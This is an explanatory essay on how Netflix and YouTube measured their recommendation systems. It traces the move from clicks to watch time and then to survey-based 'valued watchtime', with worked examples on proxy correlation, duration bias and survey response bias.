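In an invented example, a company's changes that raise viewing tend to lower retention. The true effects on each metric have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.3, so their covariance is −0.3. The noise in each metric has a variance of 4, and because heavy viewers also tend to keep their subscriptions, the noise in the two metrics has a correlation of 0.6 and a covariance of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The measured effects then have a covariance of −0.3 + 2.4 = 2.1 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a correlation of 2.1/5 = 0.42. Viewing therefore looks like a decent proxy for retention, even though changes that raise it usually lower retention.

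Running more tests of the same size doesn't help, because it only measures the wrong number more precisely. Larger tests do help.

| Users in each test, compared with the example | Variance of the noise | Correlation of measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 4 | 0.42 |
| 4 times as many | 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 times as many | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 times as many | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| 100 times as many | 0.04 | −0.27 |

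If the effects are normally distributed, changes that score 1 SD above average on measured viewing will show an average gain of 0.94 in measured retention but actually reduce retention by an average of 0.13. A company that launched these changes would lose subscribers while still measuring gains in its tests.

One remedy is to estimate the noise using data from the company's many users, then subtract it. In the example, this recovers the true covariance (2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3) and the true variance (5 − 4 = 1). When Bibaut and colleagues applied this correction to smaller samples from real Netflix tests, it reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. They measured error against the corrected figure from the full-sized tests, so the result shows that the method works well on smaller samples but doesn't establish that the full-sized figure was right.

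Even after the correction, viewing doesn't capture every effect on retention. A change might reduce cancellations directly, for instance by making the app crash less, without affecting viewing much. If such direct effects are unrelated to the effects on viewing, the corrected slope still estimates how much retention changes through viewing, but it doesn't include the direct effects.

Netflix used these methods to build a new proxy from several metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares it with the old one on 123 past A/B tests, most of which tested product changes meant to increase engagement. The new proxy did better, so Netflix adopted it, and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written. This is much better evidence than the strong correlation that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported in 2015, which may have come partly from shared noise.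 But the proxy's target was still Netflix's main long-term business metric, not survey answers.

### What the recommender adds to viewing

A thriller fan who watches a thriller Netflix recommended might have found it anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the viewing that recommendations caused from the viewing that would have happened without them, using 35 days of data from about 2 million American users in early 2025.

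In their model, a member chooses each day between about 7,000 titles and watching nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the member's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The chance of choosing it is:

e^(its appeal) / (1 + the sum of e^(appeal) over all titles)

The 1 stands for watching nothing. If the catalog had only one title, an appeal of −3 would give that title a 4.7% chance of being watched, and a recommendation bonus of 1.1 would raise the chance to 13%.

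The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them. Zielnicki and colleagues used the random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations in order to learn. They controlled for what the recommender knew about each member and treated the remaining differences in what members saw as random. To check their model, they ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, showing more of some categories and less of others. The model's predictions of where viewers would go instead had a correlation of 0.86 with where they went.

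They then simulated replacing the recommender with simpler ones.

| Replacement | Change in the chance of watching anything on a given day | Change in how concentrated viewing is on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

The matrix factorization system was a basic, untuned version, so 4% may overstate ten years of progress. But the researchers think the estimated losses are probably too low, because people would trust worse recommendations less.

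Zielnicki and colleagues also compared members who saw a recommended title with average members who didn't. About 51% of the difference in their chance of watching it came from the first group already being more interested in the title, 42% from their stronger response to the recommendation, and only 7% from the boost a recommendation would give with any member. The recommender evidently works mostly by matching titles to people, which is more reassuring than if it could get anyone to watch whatever it promoted. But it matches people with titles they will play, which they may not be glad afterwards to have watched.

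The researchers decline to say precisely how much users benefit. They treat diverse viewing as a good sign for long-term satisfaction, but the evidence Aridor cites for this in Kellogg Insight comes from other streaming platforms.

### More viewing and more thumbs in 2025

Aridor and colleagues tested recent changes to the recommender in an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix kept some of them on a frozen version of the recommender while the others received every update.

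With the updates, people watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up. But the share of plays that got a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. The shares watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes didn't change measurably, and neither did the ratio of positive to negative thumbs.

Averages can fall even if nobody got worse recommendations. Suppose someone used to watch ten titles and like six of them. A better recommender persuades them to try an eleventh, which they have a 50% chance of liking. They now like 6.5 titles on average, but the share they like falls from 60% to 59%. Aridor and colleagues found that members did tend to play less suitable titles as they played more, which fits this explanation. When they tried to separate the extra plays from those that replaced titles members would have watched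 anyway, they couldn't determine whether the replacements were better or worse.

Total viewing and total thumbs-up both rose, but thumbs-up per play did not. Thumbs ratings are the closest thing in this experiment to asking people what they thought, since Netflix showed a prompt after long enough plays. But the ratings were voluntary, and the recommender was optimized to increase thumbs-up, so the rise is weaker evidence of satisfaction than a rise in a metric it was not optimized for.

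Netflix has publicly described surveys mainly as a tool for designing the product. Besides the complaints about the single thumb, it has described a sign-up survey in which new members choose titles they like, to give the recommender a starting point. None of the Netflix articles discussed here compares reported satisfaction with viewing or retention. The 2025 experiment was large enough to make that comparison possible, though not easy. If Netflix had split its members evenly, about 3.7% of each group would have had to answer a survey for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

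## 2011 to 2016: YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

Unlike Netflix, which selects the films in its catalog, YouTube lets anyone upload a video and choose its title and thumbnail, the still image people see before they click. In 2011, uploaders' advertising income depended on views, so a misleading title could pay well, and YouTube's recommendations helped spread videos with such titles.

### What clicks rewarded

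Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team cared most about views. Its engineers trained the recommender to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). The team then noticed that people were leaving videos unfinished and moving on to others. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a knockout punch and get a video of a man talking about it in his living room. If they tried three such videos before finding the footage, YouTube counted four views, a better result by that measure than if it had shown them the footage first.

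In a 2012 WNYC Studios radio interview, Goodrow compared the old ranking to a shop that recommends whichever camera most people buy. It would be better if customers later told the shop how much they liked the camera, and Goodrow presented watch time as the equivalent for videos. But watch time is more like the number of hours each customer spent holding the camera than a survey of what they thought of it. Those hours could be high because the camera was wonderful or because its menus were confusing.

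### The change in March 2012

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." In *Stretch*, the YouTube chapter of John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*, Wojcicki and Goodrow recall that many people at Google thought this was heresy, because Google had designed its search engine to send people elsewhere as quickly as possible. The change would also reduce views, which creators cared about, and since ads ran only before a video started, fewer views meant less revenue. Goodrow needed six months to win the argument.

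In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that it would still consider clicks but would now give the most weight to engagement, especially time watched. The new system went live on March 15, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Some creators phoned to ask whether YouTube was broken. One creator, who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, complained about having to go back to work.

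In October 2012 YouTube began ranking search results by time watched too. This was a bold step because people often search to look something up, and Kelly and Belkin had found little relation between the time people spent on a page and its usefulness for their task.

### Watch time and retention after the change

YouTube reported in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, an August 2012 post, that total viewing time rose immediately, but it gave no figure. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) reported instead that both views and total viewing time fell. The average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95.

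If views fall by 20%, the average view has to become 25% longer to keep total time level. Softpedia's figures show an increase of 17%, which would leave total time about 7% lower. However, the 20% was a one-day drop, and Softpedia's averages cover a longer period. Softpedia also wrote that time on the site had "obviously" fallen with views, which sounds more like an inference than a measurement. YouTube had the complete logs, so its account is probably right, but outsiders can't tell how big the increase was.

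There is even less evidence on retention. Cunningham and colleagues write that the switch produced a long-term increase in retention, citing *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by Goodrow on YouTube's blog. That post includes the 20% fall in views but no retention figure. The closest evidence is Goodrow's remark to Business Insider that just as many people were visiting the site as before. This suggests the change didn't drive people away, but it doesn't show that they returned more often. YouTube also said that watch time had grown 50% a year since 2012, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that growth came from the new ranking.

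The August 2012 post adds to the confusion by using "retention" to mean the share of a video that viewers play, which is a form of engagement.

The change probably made viewers more satisfied, though YouTube published no survey results showing this. Someone who clicks on a boxing match and leaves after four seconds is unlikely to be pleased. But like reading time on Usenet, watch time is stronger evidence that a video is junk than that one good video is better than another.

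### How to rank by expected minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks, one to find candidate videos and another to rank them. The ranking network estimates how many minutes a user will watch each time the system shows them a video, whether or not they click.

It does this with a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression trained on clicks learns the odds of a click, which are the number of impressions with a click divided by the number without. Covington and Adams give each clicked impression a weight equal to the time watched, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. A click followed by four minutes of viewing therefore counts four times as much as a click followed by one minute. The odds that the model learns become:

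learned odds = total minutes watched / impressions without a click

In an invented example, YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 20 |
| Total minutes watched | 25 | 80 |
| Minutes per click | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 50/950 = 0.053 | 20/980 = 0.020 |
| Odds weighted by minutes | 25/950 = 0.026 | 80/980 = 0.082 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.025 | 0.080 |

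Ranking by clicks puts A first, and ranking by watch time puts B first. Clicks still matter, because watch time per impression is the click rate multiplied by the average minutes watched per click. If people keep leaving A after half a minute, it needs 160 clicks to match B's 80 minutes, eight times as many as B needs. So a video with a misleading thumbnail can still rank first by watch time, but only if it gets far more clicks than the others.

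The weighted odds are slightly too high because they leave clicked impressions out of the denominator. srome, in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, derives the size of the error:

learned odds = minutes per impression × 1 / (1 − click rate)

The estimate is about 5% too high when the click rate is 5%, and about 2% too high when it is 2%. Logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds, about −2.5 for video B, so the system raises e to that power to get 0.082. An ordinary classifier would convert the logarithm into a probability between 0 and 1, which would not work as an estimate of minutes.

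The approximation fails when clicks are common. In srome's simulation with a 50% click rate, the true average was 6.3 and the model estimated 12.6. Errors of this size can also put videos in the wrong order. For example, if videos C and D each get 1,000 impressions, 600 people might click on C and watch for one minute each, while 200 click on D and watch for four. D averages 0.8 minutes per impression and C only 0.6. But the weighted odds are 800/800 = 1 for D and 600/400 = 1.5 for C, so the model ranks C higher. srome notes that in TikTok-style feeds, where most videos start playing automatically, engineers have adapted the method by replacing the click with something rarer, such as watching beyond a set time.

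In its August 2012 post, YouTube described favoring videos that lead to more viewing overall, including whatever the person watches next, and not just more minutes on one video. By that standard, someone who finds what they need and closes the site contributes less viewing than someone who is still looking.

### Why long videos gain an advantage

To persuade colleagues, Goodrow used the example of someone searching YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. Engineers from Google Search wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one. The reason Wojcicki and Goodrow give is that someone who watches seven minutes of the long video, or even two, is "by definition" happier than someone who finishes the short one.

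This is the weakest part of the case for watch time. YouTube could have asked the viewer with the untied bow tie whether they were happier. If longer viewing means happier viewers by definition, no survey could show that watch time is a poor measure of happiness.

Total watch time favors long videos even when people like short ones just as much, because a viewing can't last longer than the video. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) later measured this bias on short-video apps and found that average watch time rose with length even among videos that users found engaging. Recommenders can exaggerate the difference. In *DVR* (2022), models trained on watch time predicted too much viewing for long videos and too little for short ones. A comparison with a system that simply ranked the longest videos first showed that the models had learned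 little beyond length.

Correcting watch time by dividing it by the video's length favors short videos, which are easier to finish. In August 2012, YouTube warned creators that shortening their videos to raise the share watched wouldn't help. It also warned against padding, since a longer video is harder to keep interesting.

A better correction is to compare each video with others of similar length. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, 2022) does this by predicting where a viewing will rank among those for videos of similar length. Suppose people typically watch 40 seconds of a one-minute video and four minutes of a ten-minute one. A viewer who finishes the one-minute tutorial has watched 1.5 times the usual amount, while one who leaves the comedy after two minutes has watched half of it. The tutorial therefore ranks higher, even though the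 comedy got twice the watch time. Zhan reports that the method increased viewing on Kuaishou, which suggests that correcting for length doesn't have to reduce engagement.

Even this correction treats everyone who finishes a video as equally interested. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) found that the share of viewers who gave explicit feedback varied among videos played to the end. It proposes estimating how long each person would have kept watching if the video had been long enough. That makes sense for music or comedy but is less helpful for the bow tie video, because a good tutorial leaves the viewer with no reason to keep watching.

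According to PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, argued in a 2026 interview that YouTube recommends longer videos because people watching on televisions want them. YouTube released no data with the interview that would separate this demand from the effect of its own recommendations.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. People were then watching about 100 million hours a day, according to a 2020 Wired article reposted by VideoNuze. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later called the goal "a religion." Goodrow told a superior that he would resign from Google if YouTube missed it. YouTube reached the goal on October 22, 2016.

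After setting the goal, the team measured the effect of every change on watch time. Engineers looked for improvements as small as 0.2% and found around 150 in 2016 alone. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%.

In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) wrote that the billion hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos. But total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each one watches, so it can grow just because more people use the site, even if viewers are no more satisfied. Wojcicki saw more potential in attracting new viewers than in "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube."

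Critics thought the pursuit of watch time had made recommendations worse. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, argued that the system favored whoever was most willing to tell fantastic lies. Goodrow replied that YouTube had no evidence that misinformation was more engaging on average, and pointed out in 2021 that flat-earth videos got far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. But a recommender selects the most engaging videos, so an average doesn't show whether it favors misinformation. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't fully answer Chaslot's complaint either because, as Goodrow acknowledged, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

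### The tabloid test

In 2015, while pursuing its billion-hour goal, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them, though it expected that this might reduce watch time. One of these videos, "World's Worst Parents," had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove.

After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, but YouTube kept the change. Watch time then recovered, and after about two and a half months it was 0.5% higher than without the demotion. Cunningham and colleagues say the comparison was with a holdout group, so general growth in YouTube's audience shouldn't explain the recovery.

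Wojcicki and Goodrow think people found more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were less accessible. A slow change in habits could produce this pattern. Suppose the demotion immediately shortens each visit by 0.875% because tempting videos are harder to find, but the number of visits then grows by 0.125% a week. Watch time would be down by about 0.75% after one week and 0.5% after three, level after seven, and up by about 0.5% after eleven.

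Platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have kept the tabloid videos, even if its only aim was to increase watch time. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it kept some users for two years on a feed with fewer quality controls.

A gain measured after three weeks can later reverse, just as a loss can, and YouTube was adopting changes for gains of as little as 0.2%. Running every test for three months would slow a team that makes 150 improvements a year. A more practical approach is to launch after a short test and keep a holdout group for longer, to at least find out whether the combined gains last.

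This was one test, and YouTube published no margins of error. The company also chose which test to talk about. Wojcicki and Goodrow mention other decisions that reduced watch time to benefit users, but they don't report whether watch time recovered afterward. The tabloid result is good evidence that a short test can be misleading, but weak evidence that watch time usually recovers after a change that improves quality.

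### Time that viewers regret

Watch time measures behavior, so its recovery doesn't directly show that people were more satisfied. Goodrow's 2021 post gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. Those hours counted in full toward the billion hours. A longer test wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because people can regret what they watched and still come back.

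Beaupré gave another example in 2026, of viewers who stay for a payoff that never arrives, and said that YouTube doesn't want to assume all time is valuable. This is a change from August 2012, when the company took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier.

YouTube has published no correlation between watch time and survey answers for 2011 to 2016, across videos, users or ranking changes. It began adding users' opinions to its recommendations in 2015, and later adopted "valued watchtime," which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars.

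## 2015 to 2026: YouTube adds survey answers to watch time

Jim McFadden, an engineer on YouTube's recommendations, watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace and thought it was particularly good. But "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this," he told Reuters in a 2017 story carried by Arab News. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and makeup tutorials. YouTube had recorded how long these people watched, but it had to ask them how they felt about what they watched.

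### How valued watch time works

YouTube asks a sample of viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. If they give any rating other than three, it also asks why. Cristos Goodrow explained in his 2021 post for YouTube that only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime."

Most viewings never get a rating, so YouTube trains a model on the survey answers it has to predict how other viewers would have answered. It withholds some answers from training and checks the model's predictions against them, which would reveal whether the model had only memorized its training data.

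Goodrow's post doesn't explain how the ranking combines predicted ratings with predicted time. The simplest way is to multiply them:

expected valued watch time = expected watch time × chance of four or five stars

In an invented example, YouTube expects someone to watch video A for 10 minutes, with a 30% chance of a high rating, and video B for 6 minutes, with an 80% chance. Multiplying the minutes by the chance of a high rating gives A 3 expected valued minutes and B 4.8, so B ranks first even though A would get more watch time.

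Multiplying the two averages assumes that people watch for the same length of time whether or not they like the video. If the 30% who would rate A highly watch for 16 minutes on average, and the others for about 7.4, the overall average is still 10 minutes, but A now has 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 valued minutes, the same as B. An accurate system therefore has to predict how long satisfied viewers will watch.

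Like watch time, valued watch time favors long videos. A one-minute bow tie tutorial with a 95% chance of a high rating gets at most 0.95 valued minutes. A comedy video that people watch for seven minutes, with a 50% chance of a high rating, gets 3.5.

### When YouTube made the change

YouTube began using viewers' opinions in some form in 2015, but its staff have given different dates for the main change. McFadden and Goodrow told Reuters that the survey-based feature arrived in January 2017. A spokeswoman later said that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction" (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*).

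These statements may describe different steps. The spokeswoman's "satisfaction" included shares, likes and dislikes as well as surveys. The 2017 feature relied on survey answers and gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down, because people use those buttons for different reasons. January 2017 is probably the best date for when predicted survey answers began to affect what YouTube promoted, since the engineers gave that date the same year and described a particular feature.

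At that time YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the worst" to "one of the best". This comparison should separate good videos from very good ones better than asking whether a video was worth the time. However, someone who had a bad week on YouTube can still rate a video from that week "one of the best".

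Even with surveys in the ranking, YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, according to a 2017 Reuters report. By April 2019 the company had two new internal metrics, according to people who described them to Bergen and Shaw. One was total time on YouTube, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time," was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but YouTube was still deciding how to calculate it.

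Quality watch time may be an early form of valued watch time. But Bergen and Shaw describe it partly as a way to reward videos that advertisers and the public would find acceptable, which viewers' star ratings don't measure.

### Who answers the surveys

A model that predicts survey answers learns only from people who answer. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem at Google, on a large, unnamed recommendation platform. Users answered about 2% of the surveys they saw, and were more likely to answer when they liked the item.

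Suppose fans account for half of all viewings on a platform and are satisfied with 80% of them, while casual viewers account for the other half and are satisfied with 40%. The true satisfaction rate is 60%. If fans answer 3% of surveys and casual viewers answer 1%, then 70% of the answers will be positive.

The researchers trained a second model to estimate each user's chance of answering, then weighted every answer by 1 divided by that chance. In the example, a casual viewer's answer counts three times as much as a fan's, which brings the average back to 60%. In a live test, the method reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. Such engagement fell most among users who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

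The weights work only if the model can predict who will answer from data about the user, the item and the context. Suppose that within each group in the example, satisfied viewers are also twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. Then 81% of the answers would be positive, and the weights would lower that only to 73%. Testing the model on withheld answers doesn't reveal the error, because those answers come from the same kinds of people as the rest. The researchers also capped the weights to keep a few rare answers from dominating, which leaves some of the bias in place.

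### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that ranks a few hundred candidate videos to follow the one someone is watching on YouTube. For each candidate, the model predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and what the researchers call satisfaction behaviors, such as likes, ratings and dismissals, where a user tells YouTube they don't want a recommendation. Likes and dismissals aren't survey answers, and the researchers don't specify whether the ratings came from surveys. When they tested the model on live users, though, they measured satisfaction with survey ratings.

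The model combines its predictions by "weighted multiplication," with weights that engineers tune by hand. Multiplying each prediction by a constant wouldn't change the order of the videos, so the weights are presumably exponents. For example, suppose video C has an expected 10 minutes of viewing and a 2% chance of a like, and video D has 6 minutes and 5%. With both exponents at 1, C scores 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and D scores 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, so D ranks higher. If the exponent on likes drops to 0.5, C scores about 1.41 and D about 1.34, so C ranks higher.

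Likes are much rarer than clicks, so it helps if a model can use what it learns about clicks to predict likes. Engineers often do this by making all the predictions share the same lower layers of a neural network. But when two behaviors have little in common, sharing can make the predictions worse. Zhao and colleagues instead used several sub-networks, called experts, and let each prediction mix them in its own proportions:

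input to a prediction = g₁ × expert 1 + g₂ × expert 2 + …

The proportions g₁, g₂ and so on add up to 1, and the model recalculates them for each candidate. For example, the click prediction might take 70% from expert 1 and 30% from expert 2, while the like prediction takes 10% and 90%. In the trained model, some of the engagement predictions shared several experts, while the satisfaction predictions tended to depend heavily on just a few. This suggests that predicting likes and ratings requires somewhat different information than predicting clicks and viewing time.

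The table compares three models with a smaller one, whose predictions all shared the same layers, in live tests. Size is the number of multiplications in the model, a rough measure of the computation needed to run it. The smaller model used 3.7 million multiplications.

| Model | Size | Time spent watching recommended videos | Satisfaction in surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model with shared layers | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
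| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Both measures rose for all three models. This evidence is unusually direct because it compares watch time with survey answers across changes to a live ranking. But the engineers had improved the predictions of both kinds of behavior and tuned the weights to do well on both measures. The tests therefore show that a better model can raise watch time and reported satisfaction together, not that maximizing watch time alone would have raised satisfaction.

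Of the first two models, the one with four experts did better on watch time, while the larger one with shared layers did better on surveys. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, so this split may be due to chance.

### Correcting for position

People tend to click on the top recommendation partly because it is at the top. A model that treats those clicks as evidence of interest will keep the video there, where it will collect more clicks. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learns how much of a click is due to the video's position and the viewer's device. During training, the system adds this network's output to the main model's estimate. When the system ranks new videos, it treats position as unknown and so ranks them by predicted appeal.

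The addition uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a click. Suppose people click on one video 10% of the time when it is in the top position and on another 5% of the time when it is in the fifth. The videos' log-odds are about −2.20 and −2.94. If the side network estimates that the top position adds 0.74 compared with the fifth, the two videos are about equally appealing.

This correction raised the engagement metric by 0.24%, while giving the main model the position as another input lowered it by 0.07%. Zhao and colleagues report no survey results for the correction, so its effect on satisfaction is unknown. YouTube was still using a model with multiple predictions in 2023, when *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) discussed how to keep its training stable.

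### Survey answers as part of the reward

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) used predicted survey answers in an earlier stage of recommendation, which finds candidates. They also worked at Google and don't name the platform, but its creators, likes, dislikes and dismissals resemble YouTube's. Their system used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns to favor those that earn more reward. The reward was originally based only on engagement.

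They first compared more than two million survey answers, on a scale of one to five, with how much of each item people had completed. The median share completed rose with the rating, but completion varied widely within each rating. People also gave very different ratings to items they had completed to a similar extent. Goodrow described a similar pattern when he answered creators' questions in 2021. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to YouTube's data, people tend to be more satisfied when they watch a larger share of a video, but viewers of some kinds of video leave early and are still satisfied.

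The researchers tested different inputs for predicting whether someone would rate an item four or five. Time spent was less predictive on its own than the item's identity, but adding it to the identities of the item and its creator improved the predictions considerably. The user's history and context alone predicted ratings as well as all the item information combined, including time spent. This may be partly because some people rate nearly everything highly. If so, a model could predict ratings fairly well and still be poor at choosing between two videos for the same person.

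Because most answers were positive, a model could also do quite well by predicting that everyone was satisfied. The researchers therefore gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportion of low ratings.

### What the new reward changed

The first version of the new reward multiplied engagement by the predicted chance of a high rating. In a live test, this reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version that worked best also set the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance was below 0.75.

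Suppose one video offers 10 minutes at a 60% chance of a high rating, and another offers 6 minutes at 80%. Simple multiplication gives the first video 6 points and the second 4.8, so the longer video ranks higher even though it is less likely to satisfy the viewer. With the cut-off, the first gets nothing. The rule is strict because a video at 74% gets nothing, while one at 76% keeps about three-quarters of its engagement reward. It could also penalize new videos if the model has too little information to predict high ratings for them confidently.

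The researchers tested the new reward for over a month against the one based only on engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfying engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

Only the first two rows measure reported satisfaction. The next two combine engagement with a separate model's predictions of survey answers, which makes them more sensitive but less direct. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are reassuring because the researchers hadn't used any of these when training models to predict survey answers.

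Christakopoulou and colleagues don't report total engagement, so their results don't show whether the gain in satisfaction reduced it. Satisfying engagement rose 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell 0.93%. If all engagement falls into one of these two categories, the total rose only if satisfying engagement made up more than about 80% of it beforehand.

### Rewarding behavior that predicts later visits

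Google researchers have also tried to improve what they call long-term user experience without surveys. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for behavior that predicts whether someone will visit more often months later. They followed two million infrequent visitors to an unnamed platform for 20 weeks, and about 2.3% became frequent visitors.

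Given the first four weeks of behavior from one person who later became a frequent visitor and one who stayed infrequent, a model could identify the future frequent visitor 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 63% among people who had consumed similar numbers of items, which means that much of the model's success came from differences in how active people already were. The best predictors were how soon people returned to the homepage and how many topics they explored.

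Wang and colleagues then changed the reward in a live recommender. To encourage variety, they used entropy, a measure of how evenly someone's viewing is spread across topics:

new reward = old reward × e^(5 × change in entropy)

Suppose someone has watched four cooking videos and four football videos. A first video about astronomy raises the entropy from 0.69 to 0.96, which multiplies its reward by about 3.9. A fifth cooking video lowers the entropy slightly, which multiplies its reward by 0.97. For someone with a longer history, one video changes the entropy much less.

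In the live test, this increased a proxy for long-term visits and a metric that the researchers describe as users' overall enjoyment, though they don't explain how they measured it. A separate reward also increased visits. It multiplied an item's value by 11 if the person soon returned to the homepage and watched something else for long enough.

These are gains in retention, and Wang and colleagues assume that people visit more often because their experience has improved. The result for variety is more convincing than the one for quick returns to the homepage, because watching more topics isn't itself a visit. Rewarding quick returns is close to rewarding visits directly, and the reward is the same whether someone returns out of habit or because they enjoy the site more.

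### Feedback buttons

Viewers can also use feedback buttons to tell YouTube what they don't want. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, tested these buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while the dislike button prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%, according to Fortune (2022).

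Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 of the participants. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to do* reports that 39.3% saw no change in their recommendations after using the controls, while 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped. Another 23% had mixed results: unwanted videos disappeared for a while and then returned. The volunteers weren't representative of YouTube's users, and people who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations may be unusually annoyed by them.

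YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She argued that such filtering could create echo chambers. Her defense is reasonable when someone presses a button to reject one video, but someone who presses "Not interested" on several similar videos is probably rejecting more than those videos, and the volunteers' complaints suggest that many people expect YouTube to infer this.

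In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to remove recommendations on that topic. "Not interested" worked best. The button may have done so much better than in Mozilla's study because an account with one strong interest and one persistent complaint is much easier to interpret than a person's mixed history and occasional clicks.

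Neither study tested the star survey. Users press the buttons voluntarily, to complain about what they have been offered, while YouTube uses the survey to ask a sample of people about videos they have watched. YouTube could make good use of the survey answers and still respond weakly when users press the buttons.

### Satisfied by false videos

In 2017 YouTube executives acknowledged to Reuters that surveys could help spread misinformation. If someone said a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best they had seen that week, YouTube would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said he would love the survey to push such videos down, but that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things."

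Engagement can track reported satisfaction even when a video is false. Someone who watches a moon-landing hoax video for an hour and gives it five stars has added an hour of valued watch time, and both the viewing and the rating may be sincere. Surveying more people or correcting for who answers wouldn't help, because the survey has measured satisfaction, as it was designed to. Guillaume Chaslot, the former Google engineer, told Reuters, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth." A viewer might lower the rating after learning the truth, but a survey about videos from the past week will usually come too early for that.

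Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube's surveys showed only a very small portion of viewers were satisfied by "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules, and many found it upsetting. But the recommender uses a model that predicts each viewer's survey answer, so it can learn to show a hoax video only to those who will rate it highly, even if most people would not.

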